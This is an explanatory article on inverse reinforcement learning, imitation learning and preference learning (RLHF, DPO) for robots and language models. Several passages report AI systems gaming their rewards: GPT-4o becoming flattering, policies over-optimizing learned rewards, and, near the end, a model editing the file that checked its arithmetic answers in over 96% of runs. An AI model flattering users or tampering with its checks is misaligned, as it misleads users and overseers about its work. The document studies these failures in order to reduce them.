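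The classifier correctly identified 79.5% of trolls and 83.2% of ordinary accounts. Luceri and colleagues call this conservative, but the classifier wrongly flagged about one ordinary account in six. If one account in a thousand were a troll, it would flag about 210 ordinary accounts for every troll it caught. The data come from a single election, and trolls who knew about the method could change their habits, though the researchers suggest this might make their campaigns less effective.

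### What the logs leave out

People's choices on a platform are hard to interpret because an algorithm selects most of their options. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli describes behavior as an approximately rational choice from a set of options that the observer has to infer. Suppose a feed shows nine political videos for every cooking video, and a viewer with no preference clicks at random. A maximum entropy model that treats both topics as equally available will infer that the viewer values political videos ln 9, or about 2.2, units more than cooking videos.

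A company can correct for this if it records what it showed users, but outside researchers rarely have that information. If the company doesn't correct for it and recommends more politics, the next month's clicks will appear to confirm the mistake. The Social Science Research Council cites Reddit's ranking algorithm as an example of this feedback, in which software adapts to people whose behavior it also influences.

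Clicks can also come from habit. Someone who opens the same app every time they wait for a bus may not enjoy it much, so a reward inferred from those visits could reflect habit rather than preference, as could one inferred from a mouse's habitual route.

Finally, most users leave too little data to be modeled individually. Luceri and colleagues required at least ten posts by each account and ten posts by others that involved it. Only 1,981 of the 1,166,760 ordinary users in their original collection met this standard, so the results describe unusually active people. The other studies pooled their users, but a pooled reward may not describe any individual user. If half of callers give every fact at once and half wait for questions, a simulator that behaves like the average caller resembles neither group.

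### What companies use instead

No company is confirmed to have used IRL to model the users of a working dialogue system or platform. In a doctoral thesis, Li (2020) proposed inferring users' rewards and then optimizing an interactive system for those rewards, and tested this in artificial environments. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), a book on simulated users of search engines and similar tools, calls IRL "particularly relevant" but presents it as an opportunity.

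Recommender systems usually predict engagement directly. A network estimates the probability that a user will click on an item, finish it, share it or hide it, and the system ranks items by a weighted sum of these probabilities. This sum resembles the reward functions in this section, but people typically choose the weights and adjust them after experiments on live users. Because clicks are an unreliable sign of satisfaction, some platforms also survey a small share of users about what they watched or read, then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer.

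Developers of dialogue systems now often use language models as simulated users. A developer describes a customer and a goal, such as changing a flight without paying a fee, and has the model write the customer's side of the conversation. The system under test replies, and another language model may grade the transcript afterward. This method doesn't require a list of possible actions, an inferred reward or recorded dialogues, although some developers train the simulated user on past chats to make it more realistic.

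A language model simulating a customer may be more patient than a real one, or explain its goal more clearly, so a system that does well with simulated users can still frustrate people. Earlier simulators had similar problems. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) reports that better scores on automatic measures did not guarantee better results with real users. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (2024) describes several cases in which the simulator that was better for training a system was worse for evaluating it. A developer who uses the same language model for training and evaluation therefore has to check it separately for each.

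## Why many teams turned to direct imitation

The language models that now play simulated callers learned mainly by predicting text that people wrote, without inferring what those people wanted. Many robotics teams similarly chose direct imitation because it avoids most of the work that IRL requires. Small errors can build up over a long task, which is the main argument against direct imitation, but this happens only under certain conditions.

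### What IRL costs in practice

For a robot arm, each new guess at the reward may require another round of reinforcement learning. *InfoGAIL* (2017), a study of imitation from images, cites this as the reason apprenticeship learning takes a lot of computation.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so the machine also needs a simulator or a safe place to fail, whereas direct imitation needs no interaction with an environment. According to *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022), one popular relative of IRL needs about three million interactions to learn standard simulated walking tasks. A real robot that acted 20 times a second would have to move continuously for almost 42 hours to collect that many.

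Inferring a reward also adds a step between the data and the behavior. If the robot behaves badly, engineers have to find out whether it learned the wrong reward or optimized the right one poorly. With Crusher, the problem was a mismatch between the learned costs and the planner. The extra step can be worth it when one reward serves many tasks, as in Google Maps.

### How small errors compound

Supervised learning normally assumes that a model will face the same kind of examples in use as in training. Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that imitation breaks this assumption, because a policy's actions affect what it faces next. A car that drifts slightly toward the shoulder gets a view of the road that the careful human driver it learned from never recorded, so its next action is likely to be worse, and it drifts further.

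Ross and Bagnell show that the loss from direct imitation can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a policy makes a mistake on 1% of steps while it stays on the expert's path, and loses one point for every bad step. Over T steps, it can lose up to roughly 0.01 × T² points. For 100 steps, that is 100 points, the most the policy could lose.

That figure is an upper limit. To see what happens in a specific case, suppose a single mistake ruins the rest of the run:

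| Error rate per step | Length of task | Average loss if the policy recovers at once | Average loss if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 steps | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 200 steps | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1% | 100 steps | 1 | 37.2 |
| 1% | 200 steps | 2 | 114.3 |

A policy with a 1% chance of error at each step completes only 37% of 100-step runs without a mistake. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it loses an average of 37 steps per run, compared with one if it recovers immediately. Without recovery, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss at much lower error rates.

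One remedy is to let the policy act and have the expert supply the right action for the situations the policy reaches. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, does this, but the expert has to stay available throughout training. Another remedy is IRL, in which the learner practices with an inferred reward. It makes its own mistakes during practice and can use the reward to learn how to recover from them.

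### When the penalty disappears

For years, researchers took the quadratic penalty to be a basic weakness of direct imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that it disappears under four conditions:

- **Log loss.** Training minimizes the log loss on the expert's actions, which is also how developers train language models to predict text.
- **A capable network.** Some setting of the network reproduces the expert's policy exactly.
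- **Shared parameters.** The same network chooses the action at every step, instead of a separate one for each step.
- **A deterministic expert.** The expert always does the same thing in the same state.

With n demonstrations and N candidate policies, the learner's total reward then falls short of the expert's by at most:

8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

R is the largest possible total reward, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 candidate policies and 95% confidence, 848 demonstrations are enough to guarantee a shortfall of no more than 10% of the maximum reward, whether the task has 100 steps or 200. Under the older analysis, the 200-step task would need twice as many demonstrations as the 100-step task.

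The difference lies in how mistakes are distributed. An average error rate of 1% over 100 steps could mean that mistakes occur independently, so that 63% of runs contain at least one. It could also mean that the policy gets every step wrong in 1% of runs and none wrong in the rest. A policy that can't recover from a mistake loses an average of 37 steps in the first case and one in the second. Training with log loss makes the expert's complete trajectories probable, so it limits the share of runs that contain any mistake. Demonstrations of only the expert's path are enough for this, because the learner is still on that path when it makes its first mistake.

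Shared parameters are nearly universal in practice, but human demonstrators often break the other two conditions. People hesitate, vary their movements and react to things the robot's cameras miss. When the expert's choices are partly random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length, unless each action matters little on its own. The same growth can occur if the network cannot represent the expert's policy.

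Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They scaled the rewards so that runs of different lengths were comparable, and found that longer runs did not significantly increase how far the learner fell short of the expert. The expert and the learner were networks of the same design, which guaranteed that the learner could represent the expert's policy. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length because longer sequences required a more complex policy.

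### Adversarial imitation against direct imitation

In 2016 Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which avoids solving a full reinforcement learning problem for every guess at the reward. It works as follows:

1. Let the policy act, and record what it does.
2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's.
3. Give the policy a higher reward for actions that the discriminator takes for the expert's.
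4. Improve the policy a little by reinforcement learning, then return to step 1.

The reward changes in every round and may be useless at the end. Once the policy copies the expert perfectly, the discriminator does no better than chance at telling them apart, so it gives every action the same reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a later version, changes the discriminator's form so that it can recover a reusable reward.

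Training two networks against each other, as GAIL does, is easy to get wrong. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) reports that GAIL was "quite unstable" without several critical implementation details. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks to find out which details matter. The way they scaled the network's inputs often had a much larger effect than their choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm.

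Some apparent successes came from a bias in the reward. In several tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls over. One common formula gives only positive rewards, so a robot can earn more by staying upright longer, whether or not it moves like the expert. Orsini and colleagues concluded that this bias accounted for much of the learning.

They also found that the best settings for learning from human demonstrations differed from the best settings for learning from another AI agent. Only two of the ten tasks used human data, so they couldn't draw general conclusions. But most research on these methods had used artificial demonstrations, and they warned that the resulting algorithms may do poorly with human demonstrations.

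Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, compared adversarial methods with direct imitation on four simulated walking or running robots. They tuned every method with the same budget and trained it five times. These are the average scores:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
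| Direct imitation | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |

Direct imitation beat GAIL and AIRL on three of the four robots but did worst on Walker2D. GMMIL, which had the best results overall, uses a fixed formula to reward the policy for resembling the demonstrations, so it needs no discriminator. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank recommend considering such non-adversarial methods first. But their choice of reinforcement learning algorithm may have held back the adversarial methods. On Walker2D, the algorithm reached less than half the demonstrations' score even when trained on the true reward.

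*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) introduced ValueDICE, an adversarial method that can learn from recordings alone. The paper reported that ValueDICE did well with a single demonstration, while direct imitation usually could not match the expert with one but could with ten.

Li and colleagues reran the one-demonstration test and added weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, to direct imitation. Direct imitation then nearly matched the expert, as ValueDICE had. ValueDICE already had a similar safeguard, and it did poorly when they removed that safeguard. They argue that the two methods should perform alike on recordings because neither has any information about states outside the demonstrations. In a simplified case, they prove that the direct imitation policy is also an optimal solution for ValueDICE.

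The test tasks also favored copying. The simulated robots start in almost the same position each time and respond predictably, so a policy that copies one complete trajectory rarely leaves it. Earlier studies obscured this by discarding most of the recorded steps, typically keeping one in 20. When Li and colleagues did the same, ValueDICE failed even with practice, while another adversarial method still worked. Adversarial imitation can be better at filling gaps in a record, but Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank see little practical reason to create such gaps on purpose.

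### Robot arms and large demonstration sets

Direct imitation has succeeded most with robot arms that handle objects. A person usually demonstrates a task by steering the arm remotely, which records the correct action at every moment. Three changes made copying these records more effective.

The first was to predict several actions at once. *Colosseum V2* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, describes a shift from continuous control to predicting key positions or "action chunks," which are short sequences of movements. If a task takes 100 actions and the robot predicts 20 at a time, it makes five decisions. With a 1% chance of error per decision, about 5% of runs would contain a mistake, compared with 63% if the robot predicted each action separately. The real gain is smaller, because a whole sequence is harder to predict than one action. A robot that completes each chunk before looking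 again also can't react if an object slips partway through.

Diffusion policies can learn from people who demonstrate the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup to the left and half to the right, a network that predicts the average will drive the arm into the cup. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and gradually refines them into a sequence of movements. Different starting numbers can lead to different sequences, so the arm can go left on one run and right on another.

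Vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, add knowledge from outside robotics. *HOST* (2026) traces their development from RT-1, which learned from a large set of robot demonstrations, to RT-2, which also used a model trained on images and text from the web. Later models such as π0.5 combine web data with demonstrations from several kinds of robot and can work in unfamiliar places. *RDGen* (2026) cites results from the GEN-0 and GEN-1 models in which performance improves predictably with more robot data and computation. *Colosseum V2* lists the need for extremely large demonstration sets as a drawback of VLA models.

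After this general training, a model needs much less data to learn a new task. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes a related model, LingBot-VA 2.0, which also learns to predict video. Its developers collected 20 demonstrations of each new task and trained one policy on all the demonstrations.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) shows how much robot pretraining can contribute. Its VLA model, VLAct, succeeded in 92.5% of trials on short tasks with one real arm, compared with 77.5% for a model without that pretraining. On a longer table-cleaning task, the scores were 86.6% and 73.3%. Each task had only ten trials, so differences on single tasks are uncertain. In cube stacking, for example, the difference was nine successes versus six.

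Policies trained on demonstrations now have a strong competitor that also infers no reward. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and Chen (2026) let a general-purpose AI model command a robot arm directly and adjust its actions during the task. It succeeded 85.6% of the time on the RoboLab-120 benchmark without training on those tasks, compared with 49.2% for a leading vision-language-action model. On real robots, it completed 104 of 108 trials across twelve tasks.

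### The reasons teams gave

Researchers have given several reasons for avoiding IRL. *InfoGAIL* cites the computation needed for repeated reinforcement learning, and *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* cites the instability of GAIL. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Pixels* that IRL is hard to use on real robots because it often depends on hand-picked reward features, strong assumptions or many demonstrations. These researchers were all presenting alternatives, so they had some incentive to stress the drawbacks. But the experiments on GAIL and ValueDICE support the complaint that adversarial methods were difficult to use and not reliably better.

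It is less certain that these drawbacks caused the shift to VLA models. A simpler explanation is that direct imitation let robotics teams reuse the networks, training methods and web data that had worked for language models. Foster and colleagues note that imitation's simplicity lets researchers draw on existing methods for supervised learning. Their theorem appeared after RT-1 and RT-2, so it can't have started the trend, but it helps explain why imitation worked better than the classic argument predicted.

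### Making IRL cheaper

Researchers who still infer rewards have tried to reduce the practice that the learner needs, for example by starting practice runs from states in the demonstrations. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and only the right sequence earns a reward. A learner that tries sequences at random needs about a million attempts on average. If it starts at the last step of a demonstration, it needs at most two attempts to find the right final action. It can then move its starting point back one step at a time and solve the whole task in 40 attempts or fewer. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, but on a real robot someone may have to put everything in place for each run.

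*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) adds the expert's recorded steps to the learner's experience and reports much faster learning on simulated robots. Orsini and colleagues had found only very small gains from a similar technique, and it significantly worsened performance on a simulated humanoid.

The argument for practice despite these drawbacks is that it teaches a learner to recover from mistakes. Foster and colleagues cite proofs by Rajaraman, Swamy and others that long tasks may degrade a learner's performance less if it can practice than if it only copies the expert, even if the expert gives no further help.

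### Learning rewards on real robots

In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026), real robot arms learned tasks through inverse reinforcement learning. People demonstrated each task 10 to 15 times by operating the robot, but the algorithm, MPAIL2, received only the resulting observations, not the commands. It had no hand-written reward, no simulator and no earlier training.

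MPAIL2 learns to predict how each possible action will change the scene. It also learns a reward that is higher for changes like those in the demonstrations than for changes in the robot's own attempts. Before each move, a planner tests many sequences of actions in the predictive model and favors those with the highest expected reward. The robot then acts, and the algorithm uses the result to update all its parts.

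Han and colleagues compared it with Diffusion Policy, a standard direct imitation method that did receive the commands. They trained each method three times per task:

| Task | MPAIL2, best saved version | MPAIL2, final version | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 100% | 62% | 94% |
| Pick up a block and place it | 82% | 68% | 12% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 34% |
| Push a block, table camera only | 63% | 59% | 26% |

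MPAIL2 learned the pick-and-place task in under 40 minutes, including the time to reset the objects. Early in training, it would miss the block and carry on with the rest of the movement, as Diffusion Policy tended to do. After about ten minutes, it had learned to retry missed grasps.

Han and colleagues picked the best versions of MPAIL2 after testing all the saved ones, so those results overstate its performance. The final version was worse than Diffusion Policy at pushing a block, about equal on the mug task, and clearly better at picking and placing. Ten demonstrations are also very few for a direct imitation policy trained from scratch. The comparison did not include a pretrained VLA model, which might have needed no more than ten.

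Removing parts of the system shows why earlier IRL methods struggled on real robots. Removing the planner cut the best success rate at picking and placing from 82% to 16%. With the predictive model also removed, the robot never succeeded at any task. An established reinforcement learning method also failed every time with the same amount of practice, even though it received the commands and a separate reward.

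Only the last row of the table comes from video alone. In the other tests, the robot also had readings from its own joints. The videos were of the robot doing the task, so the experiment does not show that MPAIL2 can learn by watching a person. An operator still had to reset the objects between attempts.

Training on one task also helped MPAIL2 learn another. After learning to push a block in one direction, it needed 20 minutes of practice to reach 90% success in the opposite direction, compared with 50 minutes to reach 88% from scratch. Diffusion Policy did worse when it started from its earlier training, succeeding 16% of the time instead of 26%.

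Xu and colleagues infer a different kind of reward from five demonstrations. Their system, FLORA, tracks how points on the gripper and the objects move. A language model writes a short program that uses these movements to estimate how close the robot is to finishing, and an optimizer adjusts the numbers in the program to fit the demonstrations. During reinforcement learning, the robot earns reward when its estimated progress increases and loses reward when it decreases.

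This is the same operation as adding heights to intersections on a road map, which changes the rewards but not the best route. But a robot that lifts an object and then drops it loses all the reward it gained from the lift, so FLORA also records milestones that a later failure does not erase.

Xu and colleagues tested FLORA on a real robot arm that inserted a peg, opened a box and unscrewed a bulb. The same reward worked without retraining when they changed the objects, their positions or the camera's viewpoint. A separate signal indicates whether the robot has succeeded, so FLORA does not have to infer the goal, and the demonstrations only help it reach the goal faster.

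## Why many teams turned to preference learning

MPAIL2 and FLORA, which learned rewards on real robot arms, could only learn tasks that someone had already demonstrated. Preference learning requires less of people, who only have to say which of two attempts is better. It became a standard part of training language models, and researchers are now trying to bring IRL back into that training.

### Judging instead of demonstrating

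In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to teach behaviors that people can recognize but not demonstrate. One example was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It is hard to steer such a robot through a backflip or write a formula for a good one, but almost anyone can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip.

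Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The robot acts, and reinforcement learning improves its policy using the current estimate of the reward.
2. The software selects pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and a person picks the better clip or calls them equal.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the reward network so that it predicts the person's choices.

Hopper learned to do one backflip after another from 900 comparisons, which took one or more of the researchers less than an hour.

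A judge can also rank performances that are beyond the judge's ability, so the learner can become better than its teacher. A learner trained on demonstrations can also surpass its teacher, as the Stanford helicopter did, but the pilot first had to attempt the stunts.

Comparisons also don't require a model of how the person plans or which options they knew about, because both options are on the screen.

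### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into rewards, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two clips. If r(A) is 3 and r(B) is 2, a person should prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. If the difference is 3, the probability is 95%.

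This is the maximum entropy rule with only two options, which gives A a probability of:

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the Bradley–Terry formula. The sum Z, which took a lot of computation on the road networks of Pittsburgh and Google Maps, now has only two terms.

If people prefer A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change this difference, so comparisons still leave some of IRL's ambiguity.

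The formula also implies that people almost never choose a much worse clip. With a difference of 5, they should do so only 0.7% of the time, but a distracted person can press the wrong button however large the difference. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which raises the figure to 5.6% and gives a single mistake less influence on the reward.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

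Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks whose true rewards they knew but hid from the algorithm. With 700 human comparisons per task, it did nearly as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward. They ran the human version only once per task, so the results provide little evidence about its reliability.

Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, the method beat the same type of reinforcement learning trained on the game's score, because people rewarded progress toward passing a car. In Q*bert, it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People took three to five seconds per comparison, so 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

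*Preference Transformer* (2023) later taught the Hopper robot to do double backflips with 300 comparisons. Its reward network uses the robot's recent history, because a single moment doesn't show how many times the robot has turned.

Text suits this approach well, because many people who could not write a good explanation can recognize one. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They began with direct imitation, called supervised fine-tuning when applied to language models. People wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to predict those answers. People then ranked several of the model's own answers to each prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of four answers contains six of them. The researchers fitted a reward model to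 the rankings and used reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to give high-scoring answers.

The last two steps are known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its starting point:

objective = average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance measures how much the model's probabilities have changed, and β sets how strongly the penalty discourages change. The penalty is useful because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answers and may give unreliable scores to very different ones.

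People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This shows how much human-written answers and human comparisons can achieve together, but not how much the comparisons contributed, because the original GPT-3 was trained on neither kind of feedback.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF requires a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning stage. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to fit the language model to the comparisons directly. The method, known as DPO, starts from the policy that would be best under the RLHF objective. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. For a given prompt, the best policy is:

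P(answer) = P₀(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β) / Z

P₀ is the starting model's probability. This is again the maximum entropy formula, except that it adjusts existing probabilities instead of treating all answers alike. Solving for the reward gives:

r(answer) = β × ln(P(answer) / P₀(answer)) + β × ln Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody could calculate it. But Z is the same for any two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels. The remaining formula depends only on the probabilities the two models give those answers, and ordinary supervised training can fit it to people's choices.

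Suppose training makes answer A four times as likely as it was and answer B half as likely. The ratio of A's probability to B's has then grown by a factor of 8. With β = 0.5, the predicted odds that people prefer A are 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.8 to one, which is a probability of 74%. If people prefer A more often than that, training increases the ratio further.

Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO was at least as good as RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text and at improving summaries. DPO is also much simpler to run because it does not need to generate new answers during training.

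### How developers train language models now

Developers rarely publish full details of how they train their leading models, but the main stages are similar. A model first learns to predict text, using large amounts of it, and then to imitate good answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where human preferences are now only one source of reward.

For mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the correct one or running a program's tests. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes this as the standard way to teach a model to reason at length before answering. This method doesn't need a person to judge each attempt, but it works only where a program can test for success.

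For other tasks, a language model can act as the judge. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model chooses between answers according to written principles, and these choices replace some human comparisons. Cai and colleagues describe a method in which one model writes a list of criteria for a task and another grades answers against it. People still decide what to reward in these methods, but they write it down instead of labeling thousands of examples.

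### How comparisons can mislead

*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) lists several problems with comparisons. When one model writes both answers, they may be so similar that people's choices are noisy. Collecting new comparisons throughout training is expensive. Some data, such as medical records, is too private to show to outside annotators.

The Bradley–Terry model may not describe people's preferences correctly. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single set of rewards can reproduce all three majority preferences. The best fit gives every answer the same reward and predicts even odds for each pair, although each person has a definite favorite.

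People's judgments can also be consistently biased, and preference learning, like IRL, can treat a consistent error as a preference. If people like being agreed with, the reward model scores agreement highly, and the language model learns to flatter. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model overly flattering. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favor agreeable answers.

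Even with unbiased judges, a policy can exploit gaps in the learned reward, a problem researchers call over-optimization. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the ball in play endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training worked better, because people could then judge the program's new behavior.

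### Bringing IRL to language models

These problems have led some researchers back to demonstrations. Language fits the IRL framework well. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the result of each action is certain because the token is added to the end of the text. A model can also practice by writing, which doesn't risk damaging a robot.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives compounding errors as a reason to prefer IRL to direct imitation. The conditions under which imitation loses this disadvantage include an expert who always answers the same question the same way, which people rarely do when writing.

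Sun and van der Schaar inferred a reward by fine-tuning a model on demonstrations, then training a network to distinguish the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. They used the fine-tuned model's answers as the good examples, rather than the demonstrations themselves, because GPT-4 had written the demonstrations and the network could have learned to recognize its style instead of what made its answers good.

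They used the reward to pick the best of many answers from the fine-tuned model, and GPT-4 judged the results:

| Comparison | Harmlessness: wins / losses | Helpfulness: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward vs. fine-tuning alone | 68% / 18% | 93% / 3% |
| Preference-based reward vs. fine-tuning alone | 49% / 25% | 94% / 2% |
| Inferred reward vs. preference-based reward | 42% / 23% | 32% / 38% |

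The reward inferred without any comparisons was better on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, so it may have favored answers that resembled its own.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make IRL almost as cheap as plain fine-tuning. The team at Google DeepMind included Markus Wulfmeier, who had worked on the Oxford cost maps, and Matt Barnes, who had worked on Google Maps. They showed that one form of IRL amounts to plain fine-tuning with an extra term. Leaving out discounting, the training penalty for each token is:

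−ln P(token) + λ × (V(before) + ln P(token) − V(after))²

V estimates the value of the text before and after the model adds the token. The first term is ordinary imitation. The second term, which disappears when λ is zero, makes each token's probability consistent with its effect on the rest of the text. The quantity in parentheses is also the inferred reward, up to a scale factor.

The researchers report gains of up to 2.16 points on English-to-German translation, where plain fine-tuning scored about 32 on a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Gains on summaries and math problems were small, but the outputs were more varied. For the largest model they timed, each training update took about 31% longer than with plain fine-tuning. GAIL, the adversarial method, was very hard to stabilize on one of the two model families.

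A version that also trained on its own generated text was hardly more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is because a language model can't take back a token, whereas a robot that misses a block can reach for it again. The added training did make the inferred reward informative. Its correlation with standard quality scores was 0.64 for summaries and 0.43 for translations, but its correlation with correct math answers was only 0.17.

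### Learning to reason from experts' answers

Reasoning models write out their work before answering and can go back and correct it, so they have more to gain from practice. Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons and answers a question. As the critic, it compares that answer with an expert's and must either pick out the expert's or declare a tie. The policy receives a reward when the critic picks its answer as the expert's, and a smaller one for a tie.

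| Task and model size | Plain fine-tuning | RARO | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine four numbers to make 24 (1.5 billion parameters) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath problems (7 billion) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to an expert's (7 billion) | 5.9% | 25.0% | not possible |

RARO gained about 14 to 19 percentage points over plain fine-tuning, but using automatic checks worked better where they were available. RARO is therefore most useful for tasks that lack them, such as poetry, although GPT-5 rather than human readers judged the poems.

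RARO also shows that IRL and preference learning now overlap. When the critic had to judge answers one at a time instead of in pairs, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 36.9%. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly infers a reward from experts' reasoning, and also uses it to rank answers and find the step where an argument goes wrong.

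### Using demonstrations and comparisons together

According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), preference data became the most widely used kind of subjective feedback largely because it is easy to collect in large amounts, but demonstrations can carry more information in personal or open-ended tasks. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, whereas a written answer shows which word to use at each step.

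Robotics researchers had already combined demonstrations with preferences for LittleDog, and Aurora does so for its trucks. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes how Ibarz and colleagues extended the 2017 preference method in 2018. They first trained the policy on human demonstrations, then added the demonstrations to the comparisons, assuming that a person's attempt is always better than the machine's.

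Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested several combinations on a language model with three billion parameters. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations for adults and children, and another model judged the answers against those of the original model. For DPO, the researchers treated each demonstration as preferred to the model's own answer. Their IRL method, PARED, infers a reward from eight features, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and length:

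| Method | Win rate without fine-tuning first | Win rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 79.0% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Both methods worked best when applied after direct imitation, and DPO without it was no better than the original model. This supports InstructGPT's order of training. PARED improved on fine-tuning alone more clearly than DPO did, since DPO's three-point gain could be due to chance. On a second model, PARED raised the win rate from 50.1% to 61.8%, but directly rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness reached 75.9%, so inferring the weights is not always worthwhile.

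A model can also over-optimize an inferred reward. When Wiliński and colleagues kept PARED's reward fixed during training, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens because the reward favored length, and the win rate was only 58.1%. Updating the reward as the model changed kept answers near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate in the table.

Demonstrations can also correct for flaws in automatic checks. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) calculate the reward by multiplying the result of the check (0 or 1) by a second network's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. A program that passes its tests but looks nothing like a person's work therefore gets little reward. Their model's accuracy at fixing bugs rose from 50% to 65%, and its edits stayed about as small as those of human programmers. A model trained on the tests alone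 tended to rewrite the whole program.

In another experiment, a model could cheat on arithmetic problems by editing the file that checked its answers. After fine-tuning and then training with only the check as its reward, it cheated more than 96% of the time. When the reward also included the demonstrations, it cheated 1% of the time, although a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating.

All these studies trained fairly small models, with at most eight billion parameters, and none reports using the result in a product. They also don't test whether demonstrations or human comparisons work better when people spend the same amount of time providing each, which a team with a fixed budget would need to know.
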